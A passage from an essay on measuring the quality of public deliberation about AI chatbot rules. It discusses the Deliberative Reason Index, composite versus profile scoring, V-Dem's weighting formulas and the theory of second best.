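One study with a control group was an experiment in Uppsala, Sweden. The organisers told the "dictate" group the norms of good deliberation at the start. The "activate" group worked out its own norms and did mindfulness exercises. Both groups then deliberated, and each forum lasted three days. The control group only answered surveys.

| Group | People surveyed | DRI before | DRI after | Change |
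|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | 26 | 0.43 | 0.67 | +0.24 |
| Dictate | 22 | 0.34 | 0.53 | +0.19 |
| Control | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that taking part in a forum improves the DRI, because both deliberating groups improved while the control group got worse. It gives much less evidence on whether participants should write their own rules. The activate group's advantage was only 0.05, and mindfulness could explain some or all of it. There was also only one group of each kind, so one especially helpful member could have raised the score for everyone in a group. The evidence for group building therefore comes mainly from the comparison across forums, which also differed in topic, country and length.

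### Consistent but mistaken

A group can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a company that wants its chatbot to argue freely supplies the briefing for the persuasion rule, and the briefing convinces everyone that users always notice when a chatbot is steering them. Participants who had believed the opposite would change their ratings of that statement, many would then rerank the options to match, and the DRI could go up.

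Niemeyer and colleagues deliberately exclude the content of the conclusion from the index. People disagree about values as well as facts, and a researcher who graded the conclusion would be substituting her own judgment for the group's. They also doubt that a slanted briefing could easily raise the score. Such a briefing would have to persuade people with diverse views on almost every aspect of the issue, and good forums provide balanced information and speakers from several sides. They report no sign that experts' framing drove the results in their 19 cases.

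This is a reasonable defence of those forums, but it depends on safeguards that the DRI doesn't measure. When a developer consults the public about its own chatbot, it may choose the experts, write the briefing and decide which statements go into the survey. An outsider would need to check all three before treating a higher DRI as a good sign.

Conformity is less of a problem for the DRI than one might expect. If participants adopted the majority's favourite option while still seeing the issue differently, the gaps between their correlations on considerations and on options would usually grow, and the DRI would fall. Participants also answer in private, so they gain nothing socially by pretending to agree. In the Uppsala groups, even pairs who still disagreed about both the considerations and the options became more consistent.

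However, the index can rise when people leave. In an Australian forum on climate change, the most determined sceptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were present, then left once they realised their views would not prevail. Niemeyer and colleagues write that the group's deliberative reason improved after they left. The people who stayed may have reasoned better without them, but the forum had also become less inclusive. A consultation judged only by its DRI would be rewarded for driving away the people who disagreed most.

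Another difficulty is that people sometimes have good but different reasons for wanting the same thing. A civil libertarian might want chatbots to present both sides because she distrusts companies that restrict speech, while a teacher might want it because he worries about gullible users. Many political compromises work like this, and a developer might welcome a rule that both could accept. Yet the pair would lower the DRI if their rankings were much more alike than their considerations. Because participants rank every option, two people with the same favourite will often differ further down the list, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

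### Dependence on the survey

The choice of survey items can change the score considerably. If the organiser in the invented example had left out the fourth option, the DRI before the discussion would have been −0.87 instead of −0.2, while the DRI afterwards would still have been 0.47. The apparent improvement would have doubled, from 0.67 to 1.33, even though the same people held the same opinions. The example exaggerates the effect because it has only three people and a handful of items, but real surveys also have short lists of options.

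The choice of survey statements can also distort the result. Almost everyone agrees that "chatbots should be honest", so a survey full of such statements would reveal little about why people disagree over persuasion. Omitting a consideration that matters a lot to some participants would make their preferences look inconsistent when they were not.

Flechtner (2025) reports in a master's thesis, *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, that researchers usually take the survey statements from long interviews and media analysis, which is slow and lacks a standard procedure. Flechtner tried to speed this up for a Swiss citizens' assembly on healthcare costs by using software to sort news articles by topic and a language model to draft statements from the most relevant articles. This lets researchers draw on many more sources than they could read themselves. But newspapers give some people far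 more space than others, so a survey based on them might miss concerns that rarely make the news.

Niemeyer and colleagues accept that DRI scores are strictly comparable only when groups answer the same survey. They give each forum its own baseline in their regressions and focus on changes within a forum. This corrects for a survey that raises or lowers both of a forum's scores equally, but not for one like the three-option survey, which lowered only the first score. A developer could fairly compare two discussion formats by using the same survey for both, but would find it much harder to defend a claim that its 0.6 on persuasion beats another company's 0.5 on medical advice.

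The manual for Umbelino and Veri's software package, *Methods for Deliberation Analysis*, gives an "original" and an "adjusted" formula for the score, so a report should state which one it used. The package can also test whether the links between considerations and options are likely to be due to chance. By default, it creates 10,000 rearranged versions of the data and counts how many score at least as high as the real group. The test cannot correct for a badly chosen set of statements.

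### Changes in knowledge and opinion

Deliberative polls measure results more simply, by comparing participants' survey answers before and after they deliberate. For example, support for letting chatbots argue on request might fall from 60% to 45%. The sample is usually large enough to suggest what the wider public would think if it had the same chance to deliberate, whereas a group of a dozen people is too small for that.

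*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), a paper on using deliberation to guide AI systems, describes changing preferences as a core feature of deliberation, ideally as people come to understand reality better. People also change their minds for worse reasons. Niemeyer and colleagues give the example of group polarisation, in which discussion pushes people towards more extreme positions. Either process can produce the same change in the percentage of participants holding each view.

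A lack of change is just as hard to interpret. Equal movements in opposite directions may leave the percentages unchanged, and some people have thought carefully about an issue before they arrive. Ben's reasoning improved in the invented example, but a poll recording only his favourite option would have shown no change.

Changes in knowledge are easier to judge because the questions have right answers. Researchers could ask participants whether a company's current rules allow its chatbot to write a campaign speech, or what experiments have found about chatbots' power to persuade. More correct answers after the discussion would be an improvement on the information dimension. But organisers might test only the facts in their own briefing. A participant who had read the slanted briefing on persuasion could then answer every question correctly and still have a one-sided picture.

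People can also learn facts without using them. Researchers can check whether the participants who learned most also changed their opinions most, and in which direction. But those participants may have been the most open-minded to begin with. A knowledge test is better evidence than the DRI that participants understand the world, but worse evidence that they have connected what they know with what they want.

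### Following ideas into the recommendations

Surveys show how participants' opinions changed but not what happened to their suggestions. In *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used language models to analyse the transcripts of an in-person assembly. They mapped delegates' suggestions, traced how these developed into recommendations, and reconstructed how each delegate's perspective changed during the assembly.

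Suppose a member of an assembly on political persuasion proposes on the first morning that chatbots label every political argument they write. That afternoon another member narrows the proposal to arguments about elections, and by the last day the recommendations have replaced the label with a duty to mention the other side. A researcher who had only the first and last versions might not see that they were related. With a record of every change, she could check whether ideas from quieter members survived as often as ideas from confident ones. This would help show whether members had an equal voice in the recommendations, which speaking times alone cannot show.

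An idea's survival isn't always a sign of merit, though. An assembly may drop an idea because someone refuted it, because the facilitator ran out of time or because nobody was listening. The transcript sometimes shows which of these happened, but a count of surviving ideas doesn't. A language model might also merge two suggestions that the speakers considered quite different, so a person should compare at least a sample of the paths with the original speeches. Tracing cannot detect a silent listener's change of mind unless she later votes or speaks differently.

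### What ideal deliberators would have concluded

By a more ambitious standard, a consultation succeeds if it reaches the conclusion that ideal deliberators would have reached. Estlund describes the underlying idea that democratic decisions might be legitimate if everyone in an ideal deliberation would have agreed to them. The standard is attractive because it assesses whether the rule deserves acceptance, which the DRI and the other measures do not.

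Nobody can observe the ideal deliberation. For a popular chatbot, it would have to include millions of people or their proxies, all free of the effects of prejudice and unequal power. It is hard to say what someone would think about political persuasion if they had never deferred to anybody. The ideal deliberators might not agree at all, or they might agree on different rules depending on which argument they heard first. An organiser who guesses their verdict can check the guess only by holding another discussion, which would have its own faults.

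People who want to use this standard therefore rely on proxies, most commonly how closely a real process resembles the ideal. Estlund calls this resemblance a natural reason to think that the process has reached the right result, but the tobacco meetings showed how it can mislead.

Another proxy is what real people think once they have heard the arguments, which the second survey in a deliberative poll measures. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) applies a related idea to individuals. It defines a person's deliberated judgments as those she reaches after examining arguments and counter-arguments, and does not require her to accept any view chosen in advance. An organiser could present participants with the best objections to their recommendation and count how many still support it. The result would still depend on who chose the objections, and some participants might keep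 their view because they are stubborn rather than convinced.

An organiser could also run several independent panels on the same rule. If five panels with different facilitators and briefings all recommended that chatbots present both sides, one talkative member or one misleading chart would be less likely to have produced the result. If the panels recommended incompatible rules, they could not all have matched a single ideal verdict. Agreement would be weaker evidence if every panel came from the same country, because the panels might share a blind spot.

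The DRI is at best an indirect measure of how close a group comes to ideal deliberation. Ideal deliberators would presumably connect their preferences to all the relevant considerations, so a very low score suggests that a real group has not done so. But a high score is compatible with many conclusions, including ones that ideal deliberators would reject.

Estlund treats the ideal as a tool for thinking about real politics, and it can help even if nobody knows the full verdict an ideal deliberation would reach. Suppose AI companies paid for most of the evidence that a panel heard about persuasion. A critic can ask which arguments would have been stronger if independent researchers had produced the evidence, and whether those arguments would have supported a stricter rule. She may be wrong about how much stricter, but she can give reasons for her answer, and the companies can dispute them.

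## Combining several dimensions into one score

The DQI and the DRI each cover only part of the ideal, and neither measures whether a developer acted on the result. Assessing a whole consultation therefore requires several scores, and two processes will often each do better on different dimensions.

Suppose an AI company wants the public's view on whether its chatbot should give dating advice to teenagers. It can afford a survey of 20,000 people or a citizens' assembly of 100, but not both. An evaluator scores each plan on four dimensions from 0 to 1, where 1 is the ideal. To keep the comparison short, she leaves out two other dimensions, information and freedom from pressure.

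| Dimension | Survey | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Equal voice | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reason-giving | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Influence | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The first three rows reflect the usual strengths and weaknesses of the two formats. The survey scores slightly higher on influence because the company finds percentages easier to use than a long report.

Each column of the table is a profile, a list of separate scores with no total. A composite score is a single number made by weighting and combining those scores. Evaluators disagree about whether to calculate one.

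### The case for a profile

A profile shows what needs fixing. The company could infer from the survey's 0.2 for reason-giving that it should ask people to explain their answers, but a total of 0.60 wouldn't point to any particular change. Liu kept the DQI's categories separate for much the same reason. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project scores countries on hundreds of indicators. *V-Dem's Conceptions of Democracy and Their Consequences* makes a similar point about countries, arguing that separate measures shift attention from broad notions of democracy to narrower, potentially more useful concepts, such as consultation and freedom of expression.

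Supporters of profiles also doubt that the dimensions have a common unit. It is hard to say how many well-argued speeches would make up for leaving out everyone who works at weekends, and any formula's answer depends on the choices of whoever picked the formula. A total can also reward the easiest improvement. The company could raise the survey's total by inviting another 10,000 people without collecting any more reasons.

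Two published checklists leave the dimensions separate. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021) sets minimum standards for evaluating citizens' assemblies and similar processes, and divides an evaluation into three steps. The evaluator first examines the integrity of the design, including how the organisers framed the question, whether their objectives were clear and legitimate, and whether the design suited those objectives. She then examines the participants' experience of deliberating, and finally how the process might have an impact.

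The guide *Was it good?*, from Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for more citizen participation, lists some of the questions an evaluator would ask about an assembly. Did the group reflect the population in age, gender, education, place of residence and migration background? Was the question suitable and easy to answer? Could everyone take part actively and as an equal? An assembly might do well on all of these and still have no effect on policy, and the evaluator would report both facts without averaging them.

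The OECD also suggests asking the organisers what worked as intended and how they dealt with unexpected problems. Organisers know things that an outsider would miss, but an AI company that evaluated its own consultation would have a reason to be generous, so readers should know who supplied each answer.

The other checklist, proposed in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025), has 19 indicators under five principles. Bernard Reber is a philosopher and a research director of Democratic Commons, a project on how language models could support civic platforms.

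| Principle | Indicators | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 3 | Can everyone make their position heard in the language of their choice? |
| Political and ethical pluralism | 3 | Does the process identify all the ethical and political positions? |
| Responsibilities | 4 | Do participants stand behind their proposals as if they would have to live under them? |
| Deliberation | 6 | Do participants justify their claims? |
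| Agreements and disagreements | 3 | Do participants accept the agreements or disagreements as legitimate? |

Reber doesn't weight the indicators or add them up. Combining them would be difficult because they aren't all the same kind of measure. One is the number of exchanges, and a meeting with twice as many isn't necessarily better. Others have yes-or-no answers. He also thinks disagreement can be of high quality, so an evaluator couldn't simply give more points for more agreement.

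He breaks each indicator into questions about five jobs an AI system might do: moderating, translating, summarising, helping people write and facilitating. For equal participation, an evaluator would ask whether a summary gives some ideas or groups more space than others, and whether the system translates some languages better than others. These questions are specific enough to test, and a single score for "AI-supported participation" would lose that detail.

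Even without a total, a checklist favours some dimensions over others through what it includes. None of Reber's 19 indicators directly measures whether the authorities acted on participants' recommendations, while impact is one of the OECD's three steps. An evaluator who uses only Reber's list in effect gives impact a weight of zero. Evaluators could also add rows for more specialised instruments that Flechtner mentions, such as the Listening Quality Index or a measure of how well people can hold several sides of a topic in mind.

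### The case for a total

The company still has to choose between the survey and the assembly. If it picks the assembly, it has decided that a gain of 0.6 on reason-giving is worth losing 0.4 on inclusion, 0.3 on equal voice and 0.1 on influence. Supporters of a total score want the company to state this trade-off publicly, so that others can challenge it and check whether the company makes the same trade-off next time. If the company published only the separate scores, it could emphasize the number of participants one year and the quality of their arguments the next.

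Researchers who run experiments also need a single score to tell whether a change made a discussion better overall. *Agora* (2026) studies a tool that uses AI personas to teach people to find consensus. The researchers coded participants' written recommendations for validity, specificity, justification and acknowledgement of other perspectives, then compared the treatment and control groups on each feature and on a composite. Readers can therefore see whether a difference in the composite comes from one feature or several.

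Supporters of profiles can rightly reply that choosing between two processes does not require a formula that ranks every possible process. A family can choose a flat by weighing the rent against the journey to work without scoring either. The family doesn't have to justify its choice to anyone else, but a company that makes rules for millions of users owes them an explanation. It doesn't need a composite score for this, but it does have to say which gains outweighed which losses, not just that it looked at the table and preferred the assembly.

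### Dominance

Sometimes the evaluator can rank two processes without assigning weights to the dimensions. One process dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Suppose the company adds a box to the survey where people can explain their answers, and the score for reason-giving rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while the other scores stay the same. The new survey dominates the old one, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree to use it. They have to assume that a higher score on one dimension is an improvement whatever the other scores are, and second-best reasoning casts doubt on that assumption.

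Checking for dominance is a good way to discard bad designs early, but it seldom settles a choice between different formats. The survey scores higher than the assembly on three of the four dimensions and lower on the other, so neither dominates. If scores on different dimensions were unrelated and never tied, one of two randomly chosen processes would dominate the other only one time in eight with four dimensions, and one time in 32 with six. With 19 indicators, the figure would be about one in 260,000.

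Real scores on different dimensions are correlated, so these figures are only a guide. A well-funded, careful organiser may do well on every dimension, which makes dominance more common. A fixed budget makes it less common, because money spent on longer discussions can't be spent on inviting more people. Companies usually choose between formats on a fixed budget, so they will often have to compare two processes where neither dominates the other.

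### Different formulas, different winners

The simplest composite is the average. With equal weights, the survey scores (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.60 and the assembly scores 0.55, but three other common formulas rank the assembly first.

| Formula | Survey | Assembly | Better process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | Survey |
| Straight-line distance from the ideal (lower is better) | 1.01 | 0.97 | Assembly |
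| Geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.52 | Assembly |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.30 | Assembly |

The formulas give different results because they differ in how far they let strength on one dimension make up for weakness on another. The average allows this fully and always at the same rate, so a gain of 0.3 on inclusion cancels a loss of 0.3 on reason-giving, even if reason-giving was already very low.

Straight-line distance is the most literal measure of how close a deliberation is to the ideal. The evaluator subtracts each score from 1 to get the shortfall, squares the shortfalls, adds them up and takes the square root. For the survey this gives √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.8² + 0.6²) = √1.02, or about 1.01. For the assembly it gives √(0.5² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.7²) = √0.94, or about 0.97. Squaring makes large shortfalls count for much more than small ones. Raising a score from 0.2 to 0.3 reduces the sum of squares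 by 0.15, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces it by only 0.03. High scores on some dimensions can still make up for a low score on another, but the lower that score is, the more it takes to offset each further drop.

Distance can be calculated in more than one way. An evaluator could add up the shortfalls without squaring them, which is how distance is measured along a grid of streets. The survey would then be 1.6 from the ideal and the assembly 1.8. The survey would again rank higher, because this method gives the same ranking as averaging the scores.

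To compute the geometric mean, the evaluator multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. The survey's product is 0.0648 and the assembly's is 0.072. Equal percentage changes count equally, so an increase from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8. A zero on any dimension makes the whole score zero, which is an extreme result if the zero only means that nobody in the coder's sample of pages gave a reason.

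If the overall score is the lowest dimension score, high scores on other dimensions can't make up for a low one. The survey's 0.2 on reason-giving would hold its overall score at 0.2 even if it were perfect on inclusion, equal voice and influence. This might be reasonable if the company regards each dimension as a separate promise to the public. But the formula compares the survey's reason-giving with the assembly's influence, so the ranking depends entirely on whether 0.2 on one scale is worse than 0.3 on the other.

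The average favors the assembly instead of the survey if reason-giving has enough weight. The survey's leads on the other three dimensions add up to 0.8, and the assembly's lead on reason-giving is 0.6. If reason-giving has a share w of the total weight and the other three dimensions divide the rest equally, the assembly wins when 0.6w is greater than 0.8(1 − w)/3, which happens once w exceeds 4/13, or about 31%. Equal weighting gives reason-giving 25%, so increasing its weight by about six percentage points is enough to reverse the result.

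### V-Dem's deliberative index

V-Dem's researchers had to make the same decisions for whole countries. They offer separate indices for five kinds of democracy, including deliberative democracy, so they use a profile at the top level and composite scores below it. In *Methodology*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) explain the choice between adding and multiplying.

Multiplying the scores for a concept's parts makes sense when every part is necessary. If a government bans opposition candidates, it hardly matters that every adult can vote. When strength in one part can make up for weakness in another, adding the scores makes more sense. Swiss women could not vote in national elections before 1971, but Coppedge and colleagues argue that Switzerland was still less undemocratic than Italy under Mussolini, because people in Switzerland were free to protest, strike and read independent newspapers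 and people in Italy were not. They find both arguments convincing and have no strong reason to prefer either, so their index of electoral democracy gives equal weight to a weighted average of the parts and to their product.

With equal weights, this compromise gives the survey 0.33 and the assembly 0.31 in the invented example. The assembly would score higher only if the product carried more than about 87% of the weight. Equal weights therefore do not always give the average and the product equal influence on the ranking. Products of several fractions are small, and here they differ by much less than the averages do.

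The deliberative democracy index combines electoral democracy (P) with a deliberative component (D), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

Index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × D + 0.5 × P^1.585 × D

A country with perfect deliberation scores 0.25 if it has no electoral democracy and 0.5 if its electoral democracy score is 0.5. The researchers chose the formula's exponent to produce exactly the second score. Swapping the two inputs, so that electoral democracy is perfect and deliberation is 0.5, raises the index to about 0.63, whereas an equal-weight average would be 0.75 either way. The formula thus reflects a political judgment that deliberation adds most to a country's democracy when its elections already work.

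Coppedge and colleagues report that scores from their official formula for electoral democracy correlate at 0.94 to 0.99 with scores from several alternatives, including pure addition and pure multiplication. This suggests that the choice of formula matters little for comparisons across the whole world, but they attribute the agreement to strong correlations between the components. Countries with clean elections usually have free newspapers too. The survey and the assembly are each strong where the other is weak, and for pairs like that the formula matters a great deal. Even when two formulas correlate highly across 180 countries, they can rank many pairs of countries with similar scores in opposite orders.

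Boswell and Corbett, in *Democracy, Interpretation and the Problem of Conceptual Ambiguity*, object to the whole approach. They call V-Dem "disaggregated but not holistic", argue that democratic quality is more than the sum of its parts, and say that better weights would not answer this objection. The same feature can mean different things in different settings. The Paris salons of the eighteenth century would score low on consultation today because they admitted so few people, but they helped create a public that could criticise the powerful.

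If Boswell and Corbett are right, profiles have the same problem, since they are also lists of parts. They recommend adding interpretive research, such as watching a parliament at work and asking its members what good debate means to them. An evaluator of an assembly on AI rules could similarly publish a short account of what happened alongside the scores. This would help readers understand a surprising score, but it wouldn't settle which process the company should run.

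### Where the weights come from

**Equal weights.** Evaluators often use equal weights because nobody has to defend them, but the result depends on how the list is divided. If the evaluator splits reason-giving into "justification" and "respect for counterarguments", and each plan keeps its original score on both halves, the assembly wins the equal-weight average by 0.60 to 0.52, even though neither process has changed. Reber's checklist has the same problem. Weighting his 19 indicators equally would give deliberation about 32% of the total and participation 16%, while weighting his five principles equally would give each of them 20%.

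Experts can discuss the dimensions and assign weights to them. *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes how experts did this for self-driving cars. At a workshop in February 2020, nineteen researchers from different disciplines discussed the criteria and scenarios at length, then gave their weights in a survey. The organisers used the Delphi method, in which participants see the group's results before they answer again. They later ran another survey in which the weights had to add up to 100%.

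The organisers of such an exercise also have to decide how much weight to give each expert. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review of ways to turn expert opinion into statistics, criticises the two easiest methods. Equal weighting assumes that all the experts know equally much, and letting experts weight themselves rewards self-promotion, since women have tended to rate their own expertise lower than men do. The review favours weights based on performance. That works for forecasts, which can be checked against what happens, but there is no known correct weight for inclusion against which to check the experts' answers. Professors of deliberation may also overrate reason-giving because they are good at it and enjoy it.

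Participants or the wider public could set the weights, which seems fitting for a process that is supposed to give them a say. But assembly members who have just spent two weekends arguing may value argument more than survey respondents do, so each process might score higher than the other under its own participants' weights. And the people whom neither process reached would have no say in how much inclusion should count.

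The company could hold a separate deliberation about the weights, but this leads to a regress. Suppose 50 people meet and decide that reason-giving deserves 40% of the weight. A critic who prefers the survey can ask whether that meeting was a good deliberation. To answer, someone would have to score the meeting on inclusion, equal voice and the other dimensions, and then weight those scores. The company could hold another meeting to choose those weights, but the critic could ask the same question about it.

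In practice, somebody stops the regress by making a decision. Coppedge and colleagues write that they "tentatively arrived" at their formula after "extensive deliberations among the authors" and other members of the research group. This openness lets readers substitute their own formula. The regress also matters less if the company needs only a rough answer. Several imperfect meetings might produce different weights for reason-giving, all above 31%. The assembly would then have the highest weighted average in every case, provided the other dimensions had roughly equal weights.

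Researchers can also estimate weights from the data, as V-Dem does for its deliberative component. Country experts rate how far political elites appeal to the common good, give reasoned justifications, respect counterarguments, consult widely and engage with society. V-Dem then uses factor analysis to estimate a single underlying quality that would explain why the five ratings rise and fall together. Ratings that follow the others closely get more weight in the score.

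V-Dem (2026) publishes the share of each indicator's variation that the others do not share.

| Indicator | Unshared variation |
|---|---|
| Common good | 0.596 |
| Reasoned justification | 0.338 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0.330 |
| Range of consultation | 0.246 |
| Engaged society | 0.241 |

In a textbook version of the model, these figures imply weights of about 28% for engaged society and 8% for the common good. V-Dem's own calculation is more elaborate, so the percentages are approximate, but the order should be similar.

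The method replaces personal preference with a calculation, but the calculation measures how indicators move together, which doesn't establish how much each one matters. Appeals to the common good may get a low weight because politicians everywhere make them, sincerely or not. Boswell and Corbett note that many theorists now welcome some appeals to emotion and particular interests. Those theorists might be happy with the low weight, but the statistics don't settle their argument with Habermas. The method would also be hard to apply to consultations on AI rules. V-Dem has more than a century of data on most countries, and there have been far too few of these consultations to estimate anything similar.

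The most principled way to choose weights is to base them on why deliberation matters. Inclusion, equal voice and influence should get most of the weight if the main purpose is legitimacy, while reason-giving and information should get most of it if the main purpose is good decisions. Coppedge and colleagues accept that the precise weights depend on one's model of democracy.

Theories disagree, so under this method a dispute about weights tends to become a dispute about theories. Theories also rarely specify numerical weights. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that four principles (agency, respect, equality and augmentation, which limits the AI's role to supporting people) are "both necessary and sufficient" for AI that strengthens democracy. According to the paper, other principles, such as transparency and safety, serve these four but cannot replace them.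 If all four are necessary, a designer has reason to multiply the scores or use the lowest one instead of averaging them, but she still doesn't know whether respect should count for 20% or 30%.

Of these five sources, only a theory of legitimacy gives a reason to weight one dimension more than another. It makes sense to start with that theory, use experts or participants to turn it into approximate weights, and treat those weights as ranges.

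### The scales behind the scores

Every formula so far has treated 0.2 and 0.8 as quantities, like lengths. But such scores often come from ordinal codes, which only rank things, like the DQI's codes for level of justification. Suppose 40% of the survey's written answers gave no reason (code 0) and 60% gave a reason with no link to the demand (code 1). The average code is 0.6, and dividing it by the maximum of 3 gives the survey's 0.2. Suppose also that 60% of the assembly's speeches had one complete justification (code 2) and 40% had more than one (code 3). The average code is then 2.4, which gives the assembly's 0.8.

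This calculation values the four codes at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Another evaluator might value them at 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, because she thinks an unconnected reason is barely better than none and a second complete justification adds little to the first. The survey's score for reason-giving would fall to 0.06 and the assembly's would rise to 0.94. The assembly would then have the higher equal-weight average, 0.585 to the survey's 0.565, although the codes for the speeches and written answers haven't changed.

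V-Dem's data show that uneven steps occur in practice. Its researchers use a statistical model to convert experts' ordinal ratings into a scale with equal intervals. In V-Dem's example, which concerns bans on political parties in Egypt, the distance between a 3 and a 4 is greater than that between a 1 and a 2. The steps on the specificity scale in *Agora* may also be uneven. That scale runs from no clear stance (0) through a general direction (1) and one specified detail (2) to several interdependent details (3), and averaging the codes treats all three steps as equal.

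The position of zero also matters. Suppose a process scores 0 on influence if the company never reads the results, and 0.2 if the company reads them but changes nothing. A stricter evaluator might count reading without acting as no influence and move zero up to that point. If the ideal stays at 1, the survey's influence score falls from 0.4 to 0.25 and the assembly's from 0.3 to 0.125.

| Formula | Survey | Assembly | Better process |
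|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.56 | 0.51 | Survey |
| Straight-line distance (lower is better) | 1.106 | 1.103 | Assembly |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.42 | Survey |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.125 | Survey |

The geometric mean and the lowest score are now both higher for the survey than for the assembly, and the two distances from the ideal are almost equal. Formulas that multiply are especially sensitive to where the zero is set because they depend on the ratios between scores. Moving the zero changed scores of 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.125 and 0.25, so the higher score went from a third more than the lower one to twice as much. An evaluator who uses such a formula should therefore describe what a zero would look like on each dimension, preferably before scoring anything.

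### Reporting a range of weights

Since nobody can prove that one set of weights is right, the evaluator can report which weights would change the ranking. For a weighted average, she varies one weight at a time and splits the remaining weight equally among the other three dimensions.

| Weight that varies | The survey wins when the weight is |
|---|---|
| Inclusion | above 14% |
| Equal voice | above 10% |
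| Reason-giving | below 31% |
| Influence | anything |

The company can therefore see which weights are worth debating. Changing the weight of influence would not affect the choice as long as the other three dimensions had equal weights, but a fairly small change in the weight of reason-giving could reverse it.

Varying one weight at a time misses some combinations, so the evaluator can also consider every possible set of weights. The survey has the higher weighted average in about 66% of these sets and the assembly in 34%. These percentages count an absurd set of weights, such as 97% for influence, as fully as a sensible one, so they aren't the probability that either method is better. The evaluator would learn more by asking people with different views for the lowest and highest weights they could accept, then checking whether the ranking holds throughout that range.

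The evaluator should vary the formula too. If the three weights other than reason-giving stay equal, the assembly overtakes the survey at 31% under the average, at about 24% under the geometric mean and at about 22% under straight-line distance. Below 22%, all three formulas rank the survey higher, and above 31% they all rank the assembly higher. Between those figures, the choice of formula decides the winner. (The lowest score ignores weights and ranks the assembly higher throughout.)

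The scores are also uncertain. If the evaluator was wrong by 0.1 about reason-giving in each process, so that the survey should have scored 0.1 and the assembly 0.9, both averages would be 0.575. Coppedge and colleagues account for this by drawing 900 plausible values for each estimated component and applying the formula to every draw. They report the median with an interval that covers 68% of the results. An evaluator could do the same on a small scale by recalculating the totals with each coder's scores in turn.

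A company can still misuse a combined score by choosing the weights after it has seen the scores on each dimension. It can make this harder by publishing the weights, the formula and what a zero means on each dimension before the consultation begins, and the score on each dimension afterwards. A reader who would give reason-giving a weight of 40% can then recalculate the ranking herself.

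## Why the process most like the ideal may not be the best available

The dominance test and every formula for a composite score rest on the assumption that a higher score on one dimension is an improvement whatever the scores on the others. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a theorem that casts doubt on assumptions of this kind, and Estlund later used the idea to argue against Cohen's mirroring view. If the same doubt applies to deliberation, a consultation could move closer to the ideal on one dimension, stay the same on all the others, and still become worse.

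### Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem

*Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens 2015) introduces the theorem with an economy that produces apples, bananas and coconuts. In an efficient economy, the prices of any two goods are in the same ratio as the costs of producing a little more of each. Here, a pound of apples costs $3 to produce and sells for $3, and a pound of bananas costs $1 to produce and sells for $1. But a monopolist charges $3 for a coconut that costs $1.50 to produce. Shoppers therefore treat a coconut and a pound of apples as equally valuable, although the economy could produce two coconuts with the resources used for a pound of apples. People would be better off with more coconuts and fewer apples.

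Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if nobody can break the monopoly, it can be a mistake for the government to keep apples and bananas at the right prices. If people are buying apples because coconuts are too expensive, some of those people will switch back to coconuts when apples are taxed. The tax puts a second price out of line with costs, but it may leave people better off overall.

The general version, which Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out in full, has nothing to do with fruit. Let F(x₁, ..., xₙ) be the value of a combination of n quantities. Let G(x₁, ..., xₙ) = 0 describe which combinations are possible, given that more of one means less of another. At the best possible combination,

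Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ for every i from 1 to n − 1.

Fᵢ is the value that a little more of xᵢ would add, and Gᵢ is how much of the available resources it would use. Each equation compares one quantity with a reference quantity, xₙ. In the fruit economy, the equation means that the rate at which shoppers would swap two goods equals the rate at which producers could switch from making one to making the other.

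Now suppose something prevents the first equation from holding, as the monopoly does:

F₁ / Fₙ = k × G₁ / Gₙ, where k is not 1.

The best combination under this extra restriction satisfies a new set of equations:

Fᵢ / Fₙ = (Gᵢ / Gₙ) × [1 + μHᵢ / (βGᵢ)] / [1 + μHₙ / (βGₙ)].

Here β and μ reflect how much the original limit and the new restriction each reduce value, and Hᵢ is the effect of a small increase in xᵢ on the broken equation. An original equation still holds only if the expressions in the two square brackets are equal. They usually aren't, because changing one quantity affects how much the others are worth. The best remaining combination therefore usually breaks some equations that the new restriction would have allowed it to satisfy.

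The proof supports only the word "usually". In their summary, which Wiens quotes in the earlier paper, Lipsey and Lancaster wrote that a second-best optimum is "achieved only by departing from all other optimum conditions", but Wiens points out that they did not prove anything so strong. Once one condition fails, the others need not hold at the new optimum, but they may. For example, they can still hold if F and G are separable, which means roughly that the effect of each quantity does not depend on the amounts of the others. Lipsey and Lancaster also drew a corollary for partial reforms, which is that while one condition remains unmet, only a study of the particular case can show whether satisfying more of the others would be an improvement.

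### Civility when others break the rules

Estlund uses only the theorem's general lesson that when one desirable condition is missing, the others may stop being desirable. He starts from the New England town meeting and asks whether all public communication should follow its strict norms.

Three imaginary people each break a condition of the ideal deliberation. Kurt owns a small publishing house and prints poetry by himself and his friends, an advantage most poets don't have, so he breaks the condition of equal access. Emma believes that states are illegitimate, so she imagines other ways of organising society instead of debating what her own country should do, which breaks the condition that everyone address a common question. Francis makes films that change the views of millions through emotion rather than argument, which breaks the condition that people persuade by reasons alone. Society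 would be worse off if all three held back, even voluntarily.

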